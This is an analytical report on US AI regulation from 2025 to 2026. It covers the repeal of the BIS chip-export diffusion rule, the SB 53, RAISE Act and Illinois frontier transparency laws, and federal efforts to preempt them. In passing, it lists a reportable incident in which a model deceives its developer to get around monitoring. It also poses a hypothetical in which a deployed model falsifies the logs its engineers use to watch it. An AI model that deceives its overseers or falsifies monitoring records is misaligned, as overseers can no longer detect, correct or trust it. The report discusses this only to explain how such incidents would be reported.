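GAO's decision left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS could drop its non-enforcement policy at any time, and the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties. An exporter that ignored the rule in June 2025 could therefore face a claim until June 2030, more than a year after the next president takes office. The exporter could argue that BIS had publicly told its officials not to enforce the rule, and a court might well find that persuasive.

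The regulations in the Code were also much stricter than the rules companies followed. The diffusion rule had replaced an older list of countries with a worldwide licence requirement. In practice, exporters still needed licences only for about 40 countries and for companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

BIS had once advised that renting out computing power was not an export. In November 2026, however, it took the view that its 2023 rules had already barred companies from supplying chips to third countries in order to rent computing power to Chinese customers. Companies that had relied on the earlier advice now had to worry that their old contracts, as well as new ones, might violate the rules.

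### The repeal of November 2026

BIS repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect immediately. BIS did not seek public comment first, so that step cannot explain the 18-month delay. The delay more likely resulted from disagreement within the government about what should replace the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interpreted this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

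A scandal may have forced a decision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid allegations about a Chinese spy linked to one of the company's customers. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the affair.

The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the scheme for approving data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Removing that scheme also ended the operators' six-monthly reports. BIS also removed the general control on model weights, which was separate from the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

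In their place, BIS required a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The new rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Shipments to American companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

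BIS will receive less information automatically than it would have under the diffusion rule, which would have required many data centre operators to send it their customer lists twice a year. Exporters must now find out whether restricted companies own or control a data centre's customers, and BIS expects them to keep records of the data centre's checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Exporters now hold most of the evidence, and officials have to know which records to ask for.

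The new rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale noted that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doubted whether it already had that power. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

BIS issued the rule repealing the diffusion rule late enough for the Congress that meets in January 2027 to overturn it under the Congressional Review Act. The act treats an overturned rule as if it had never taken effect, so on a plain reading, a resolution overturning the repeal would restore the diffusion rule and its reporting duties to the Code of Federal Regulations. Trump would almost certainly veto such a resolution.

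## The narrower transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. It kept many of the earlier bill's disclosure requirements but left out most of its precautions. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Because all three are statutes, a governor cannot repeal them alone.

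### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025, with Bommasani and Singer as lead writers. The report offered principles for regulating the most advanced models without supporting or opposing any bill.

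The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) described the California report's approach as "trust but verify". It listed the main recommendations as evidence-based policymaking, transparency, adverse event reporting, and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes.

Transparency and incident reporting became the core of SB 53. In the bill's findings, the legislature cited the working group and called whistleblower protections a key instrument of transparency. The final law did less to make its thresholds adaptive. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers the bill covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Office of the Governor of California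 (2025) listed this annual review under "responsiveness". The process is slow because legislators would have to pass a new bill each time developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

Legislators also removed the bill's independent audit requirement, the part that best matched the word "verify". According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers would have needed an audit every year from 2030. The auditor would have judged whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and would have sent a short summary to the Attorney General.

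### How SB 53 shrank in 2025

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns. He dropped the audits and the protection for contractors who report dangers. He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would no longer have to publish assessments of models they used internally, and they would have to report most incidents only if someone had been hurt.

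One change broadened the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

Anthropic and a large coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups had not had time to respond to the latest amendments, so its list of positions may overstate the opposition to the final text.

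### Who has to report in California

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. The federal proposal of September 2024 might have allowed companies to do this.

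SB 53 places its most demanding duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law has no test based on training costs.

Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The run costs about $417 million at $2 per chip-hour, with the chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. SB 1047 would have covered the start-up in full. Under SB 53 it must publish a basic report when it releases the model, report serious incidents and leave its safety staff free to warn officials, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. It is also exempt from the law's civil penalty, which applies only to large developers.

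### What companies must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights, whether outsiders assess its models, and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally might evade oversight.

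The law sets no standard for how well a developer must do any of these things. A developer that never uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. But a developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it for failing to. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The basic report need only include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that many companies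 already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a protocol before they began training a model. Under SB 53, a developer that already has a framework can train a new model without telling anyone about it until release.

Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full version on request, but SB 53 does not, so the state may need an investigation or a lawsuit to find out whether a redaction was justified.

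### What companies must tell the state in confidence

A developer might use a model internally for months before releasing it. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

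These summaries are about as frequent as the reports BIS proposed in 2024, but they cover risks rather than training plans. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send, though its framework would have to explain how it managed internal risks.

Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to OES. The law defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
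- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events in which nobody has yet come to harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model and quietly began to use them, the developer would have no duty to report the theft to OES. This is probably the law's most damaging omission, because officials could do the most about a theft before anyone used the model to hurt people. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

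A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but OES does not have to review their reports.

The incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' complaints are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. From 2027, OES must send the legislature and the Governor an anonymised summary of incidents every year. So few companies exceed the compute threshold that OES may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

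### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

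In court, an employee has to show only that the warning more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the warning. These rules are generous to employees but cover few of them. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a danger, for example, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

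The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a fine is unlikely to deter a company with strong commercial reasons to conceal something, though the publicity might.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

The table compares SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it in August 2024.

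| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | Kept |
| Financial test | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Replaced |
| Safety document | Published before training, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance | Published framework on ten subjects | Weakened |
| Changes to that document | Published within 30 days | Published within 30 days, with a justification | Strengthened |
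| Report at release | Signed statement to the Attorney General within 30 days | Public transparency report | Replaced |
| Internal use | Assessment required before use | Summaries of any assessments sent to OES | Duty to assess dropped; summaries added |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours; increased risk was enough | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; usually only after harm | Weakened |
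| Annual summary of incidents | None | Anonymised, from 2027 | Added |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers working on risk | Employees responsible for safety incidents | Weakened |
| Full documents for the Attorney General | On request | No equivalent right | Dropped |
| Records of cluster customers | Kept for seven years | None | Dropped |
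| Ability to shut models down | Required | None | Dropped |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | None | Dropped |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat violations, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million, with no harm needed | Smaller but easier to impose |
| City and county rules | No provision | Barred if specifically about catastrophic risk from frontier developers | Added |

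SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the Attorney General seek a fine for a missing document, a late incident report or a materially false statement even if nobody has been harmed. It exempts false statements that the company made reasonably and in good faith. Under SB 1047, a company that failed to publish its protocol would mainly have risked a court order to comply.

The bill also included the three main changes that Anthropic had sought and Wiener had refused a year earlier, in 2024. It gave companies 15 days to report incidents, dropped the requirement to keep customer records for computing clusters, and protected fewer whistleblowers. Other companies also wanted a lighter law, so this does not prove that Anthropic was responsible for the changes.

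Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by their size and ignoring how people used them. Both criticisms apply to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and does not distinguish between risky and harmless uses. His decision to sign it suggests that in 2024 he had objected more to the duties in SB 1047 than to how it selected models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that state legislators had turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

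### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it for six months and spent part of that time negotiating a different text.

A New York governor can offer to sign a bill if legislators agree to amend it immediately after. The New York Law Journal (2025) notes that Hochul has actively used these "chapter amendments". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators agreed to replace its entire text with California's language. City & State (2025) called her proposal a "complete rewrite" and reported that the two sides at first seemed deadlocked. Legislative leaders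 then won some stronger terms, and she signed the act on 19 December 2025.

Hochul signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the amendments narrowed the definition of a covered developer, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that MultiState says earlier drafts contained. The amendments also let a company reporting an incident distinguish between what it controlled and what third parties did, which may limit its liability.

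The main provision left from the original bill was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a fifth of the time California allows. The New York Law Journal concluded that the new law did not go substantively further than SB 53. That fairly describes most of the act, but the shorter deadline could matter a great deal in an emergency.

Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed the rewrite. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), it said that aligning the act with California's law would reduce "patchwork policy". In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores also presented the signing as a victory won despite millions of dollars of lobbying by large technology firms.

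The lobbying probably had some effect, since Hochul's proposal was close to what the trade group wanted. But she also had a practical reason to copy California, since companies could then comply with both laws using much the same documents. Hochul could negotiate the text, which Newsom could not do once SB 1047 reached his desk, and this may have saved the act.

### One incident under both deadlines

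Suppose a large developer uses a new model to maintain its own software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers confirm that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. They were not running a test, nobody has been hurt, and they conclude that the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Assume that this counts as an incident in both states and that both reporting periods start when the engineers confirm it.

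| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 9 a.m. on 2 March | Alert a suitable authority, under California law, only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 9 a.m. on 4 March | Report to New York |
| 16 March | Report to California's OES |

In practice the New York deadline would govern. Once the company has written a report for New York, it has little reason to wait another 12 days before sending one to California. California also lets developers amend a report after filing it, so the company would not have to delay filing to investigate further.

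If the company responded by changing its framework on 20 March, it would have to publish the new version and a justification by 19 April. California's law would not require the justification to mention the incident, which might first become public as part of an anonymised total in OES's January 2028 report.

If someone had copied the model's weights and nobody had been hurt, California would have required no incident report at all.

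### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found it very similar in scope and substance to the California and New York laws, with one prominent exception: developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

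Illinois will require audits from 2028. Its Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Ten months before Illinois acted, California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 that would have applied from 2030. New York also initially passed a similar requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

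The duties begin at different times in the three states. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Date | State | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California | SB 53's duties on developers |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | Enforcement of the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | Disclosures to the state and whistleblower duties |
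| 1 January 2027 | California | Annual state reports on incidents and whistleblowers' complaints |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Frameworks and independent audits for large developers |

The audits will check whether companies follow their own frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center. They could catch a developer that skips a promised test to meet a launch date, which outsiders would struggle to discover from published documents. But they will not show whether the promised tests are any good.

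Audits may also encourage companies to promise less. An auditor can easily establish whether a developer kept a promise to have outside biologists test every new model for a month, but a promise to do "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. California's rule that companies must follow their own frameworks creates the same incentive, and audits strengthen it by making broken promises more likely to be discovered. The states could reduce the problem by setting minimum standards for frameworks, but that would revive some of the argument over SB 1047.

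Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto one, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois act adds to an "emerging patchwork". The first description seems more accurate for the largest developers, which can meet most of the requirements with one framework, work to the shortest deadline and pay for the Illinois audit. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few companies could afford to withdraw from them.

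### California's laws of September 2026

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on the independent assessment of AI. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor, while the California laws mainly set out who qualifies as one. The California laws do not appear to restore the compulsory audits that were dropped from SB 53, but they remove one practical objection to such audits. In 2024, Anthropic worried that auditors would police vague duties, and an auditor chosen and paid by a developer has an obvious reason to be lenient. A registry with rules on independence gives California a starting point if it later makes audits compulsory, and developers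 could also use it to find an auditor who meets Illinois's requirement.

Newsom said the scale of the technology demanded "sustained action from every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

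Other legislatures have taken up the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

### Do the laws only codify what companies already did?

A common criticism of SB 53 is that it mostly requires large developers to do what they were doing anyway. The legislature partly agreed, writing in the bill's findings that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that some companies' reports were inconsistent and insufficient.

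*Introducing SB53.info*, which explains a 2025 draft of the bill that still included audits, describes the change as small. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already written safety policies that met many of the requirements, and xAI had a draft that met a few. The bill would have required one lagging company to write its first policy and the others to strengthen theirs.

The criticism is largely right about the frameworks and the reports published when a model is released, but it is less convincing about the rest of SB 53. Before the law, a developer had no general duty to send California summaries of the risks from models it used internally, or to report a model that deceived its monitors. The whistleblower rules also gave employees legal rights that a company's voluntary policy could not.

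Supporters reply that a voluntary policy lasts only as long as the company wants it to. A developer that falls behind may be tempted to skip a month of testing, and its competitors then have a reason to do the same. The law makes this harder because it applies to every large developer, including any that never volunteered. It also turns a company's published commitments into duties that a state can enforce.

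However, SB 53 does much more to keep companies publishing frameworks than to stop them from weakening the promises in them. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons. It could replace this with a promise to "consider" the danger before release, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General could not seek a fine merely for the lower standard, but could seek one if the company took the framework down, or if it left the old promise on its website and released such a model anyway.

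## Attempts to override the state laws, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, four months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating a federal reporting duty in their place. Over the next year and a half, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to override state AI laws through legislation, lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements. As of early December 2026, none of these attempts had displaced the California, New York or Illinois transparency laws.

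### The moratorium and the defence bill

Republican leaders put the ten-year moratorium in a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Provisions in such bills must affect federal spending or revenue, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

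The Senate's vote count overstates the opposition to preemption. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the moratorium had real opponents in both parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, feared that it would override laws protecting children and Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI imitation.

Later in 2025, supporters tried to add the moratorium to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it nearly every year. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this effort even less successful than the first. With a statute unlikely, Trump turned to an executive order.

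### What Executive Order 14365 could do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. In the order, he declared a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI to be American policy and objected to a patchwork of 50 state regimes.

The order could not cancel a state law, because the Constitution does not make the President's instructions supreme over state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas was not bound by a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote of Trump's order that the President cannot "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can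 Erase State AI* (2026).

The order therefore directed officials to use their existing powers against state laws. It required the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force's lawyers could argue that a state law conflicted with federal regulations or unconstitutionally burdened interstate trade.

Both arguments are hard to make against a law like SB 53. The administration revoked Biden's order and left the Commerce rules unfinished, which gave up the federal reporting rules that a state law might have conflicted with. The argument about trade became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

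The order would also make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) gives states $42.5 billion for internet access, and the restriction would apply to what is left after they have paid for new networks. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but an agency generally needs Congress's authority to add its own. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

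Despite the threat to funding, Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and Connecticut enacted SB 5, a broad AI law. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group.

The order also required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC would need authority from Congress to do this, and its main statute, which dates from 1934, covers communication by wire and radio. A court might well doubt that the statute extends to how a company tests whether a model can help with biological weapons.

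Finally, the order called for a legislative proposal. The White House published one on 20 March 2026, again advocating a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed the proposal, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

### Pressure on Utah and Colorado

Utah's HB 286 closely resembled SB 53. It applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fell on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. They would also have had to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a former Google salesman.

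In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force, but the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

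The letter probably did more to prevent a reporting mandate than anything in the executive order. It reached Republican legislators before they had voted on the bill, when they could do what the President wanted by not acting. The governors of California, New York and Illinois are Democrats and had much less reason to comply.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and required measures against algorithmic discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

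Colorado had been reconsidering the act for two years, though the lawsuits may have hastened the change. When Polis signed the act, he asked legislators to revise it, and in 2025 they postponed its start. The legislature kept disclosure duties but dropped duties to take precautions, as California's did after SB 1047.

### The FTC's argument about deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business conduct. Executive Order 14365 required it to explain when that law preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement.

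FTC (2026) argued in its announcement that Colorado's act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Suppose a state law makes an AI company liable if its hiring software disadvantages a racial group, and the company adjusts the software's rankings to avoid a lawsuit without telling anyone. Under this argument, the company has broken federal law by deceiving its customers, who thought they were buying the most accurate rankings it could produce. If a company cannot obey the state law without breaking the federal one, the federal law overrides the state law.

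This reasoning has a gap. The National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* makes clear that the deception lies in keeping the adjustment secret. A company could therefore obey both laws by telling its customers about the adjustment. A policy statement also does not bind courts. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and Moriarty found that the statement barely argues for preemption. The ACLU's comment (2026) pointed out that some uses of AI models are speech protected by the First Amendment, which would limit the FTC's power to police their outputs.

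The theory would not affect the frontier transparency laws even if a court accepted it. SB 53 requires a company to publish how it manages catastrophic risk but does not require it to change its models' outputs.

On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still describing the statement as a proposal and asking whether the FTC's theory or the Justice Department's task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

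### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment poses a more serious legal threat to reporting mandates because it also protects a right not to speak. Executive Order 14365 directed the Commerce Secretary to look for state laws that might violate it by forcing AI companies to disclose information. The First Amendment applies equally to federal law, so a ruling that SB 53's duties violated it would also endanger any similar duties that Congress enacted.

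How strictly a court reviews a disclosure law depends on what the company has to say:

- If the law compels speech on a matter of opinion or public controversy, the court usually applies strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- If the law regulates commercial speech, such as advertising, the court usually applies intermediate scrutiny, under *Central Hudson* (1980). The law must directly advance a substantial interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.
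- If the law requires only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's goods or services, the court may apply the lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985). The duty must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. In that case the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee if you lose" to say that losing clients might still owe court costs.

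California has lost important cases under strict scrutiny. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a California law requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Although businesses had to give the state their assessments only on request, the court held that the law probably compelled speech unlawfully because it made companies give opinions about harmful content.

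A month later the same court ruled for X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company. A California law required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found that these reports would go beyond facts about a product and reveal a company's views on controversial subjects. In 2025 California agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit also suspended a California law on climate-risk reports while it heard an appeal.

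AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the frontier laws. It requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and forced it to disclose trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but did not settle whether it is constitutional.

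Some duties in SB 53 are more exposed to this argument than others. The lenient test probably applies to a release date or a report of stolen model weights, because these are facts about a product or an event. The duty to summarize catastrophic risk is more vulnerable because, much like the children's law, it requires a company to judge a danger that experts disagree about.

California would have a good defense because SB 53 differs from the children's law and the social media law. Those laws both concerned content that people post and read, so reporting to the state may pressure a company to remove lawful speech. An SB 53 framework describes how a developer tests and safeguards its own product. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own methods and thresholds, so the state does not dictate the opinions in the framework. This freedom makes the frameworks weaker as safety rules but easier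 to defend in court.

### The cost of conflicting state rules

The industry's main argument is that a company should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. At a panel in December 2026, its president, Matt Schruers, said that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that websites would need to do so. He added that states may define AI products differently, and that small companies may leave a state if compliance costs too much.

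CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on two assumptions: that state laws substantially slow adoption, and that adoption raises productivity and taxable income. If preemption sped up adoption by only half as much as he assumed, and revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about

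$39 billion + ($561 billion ÷ 2) ≈ $320 billion.

The estimate and the count of bills are of little use for judging reporting mandates. Most of the 131 new laws did not concern frontier developers. The California, New York and Illinois laws exempt small companies from their main duties and are similar enough that a large company can comply with all three together. A hospital is unlikely to decide against buying an AI system because its developer had to publish a safety framework.

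State legislators reply that they acted because Congress had not. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy, and said he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The second point concedes a good deal to the industry, since catastrophic risk is the subject of SB 53 and was also a subject of his own bill. Butler said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give companies one standard without weakening those protections.

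### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that oppose strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Much of it came from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First Action. He also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June 2026 urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

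In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These results are poor evidence of which side spent its money better, because both networks supported candidates from both parties, and a voter worried about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on incident reports.

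In Utah, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. The White House's opposition to his bill evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him, though other issues may have decided the race.

### The June 2026 House draft

Advertisers targeted Trahan because she was working on a federal AI bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In 2024 Obernolte had challenged the Biden administration's use of the Defense Production Act to collect AI reports. In 2026 he proposed that Congress itself require companies to report.

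On 4 June 2026 the two published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a new model. Licensed auditors with full access to a company's records and staff would have checked its compliance every six months. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years.

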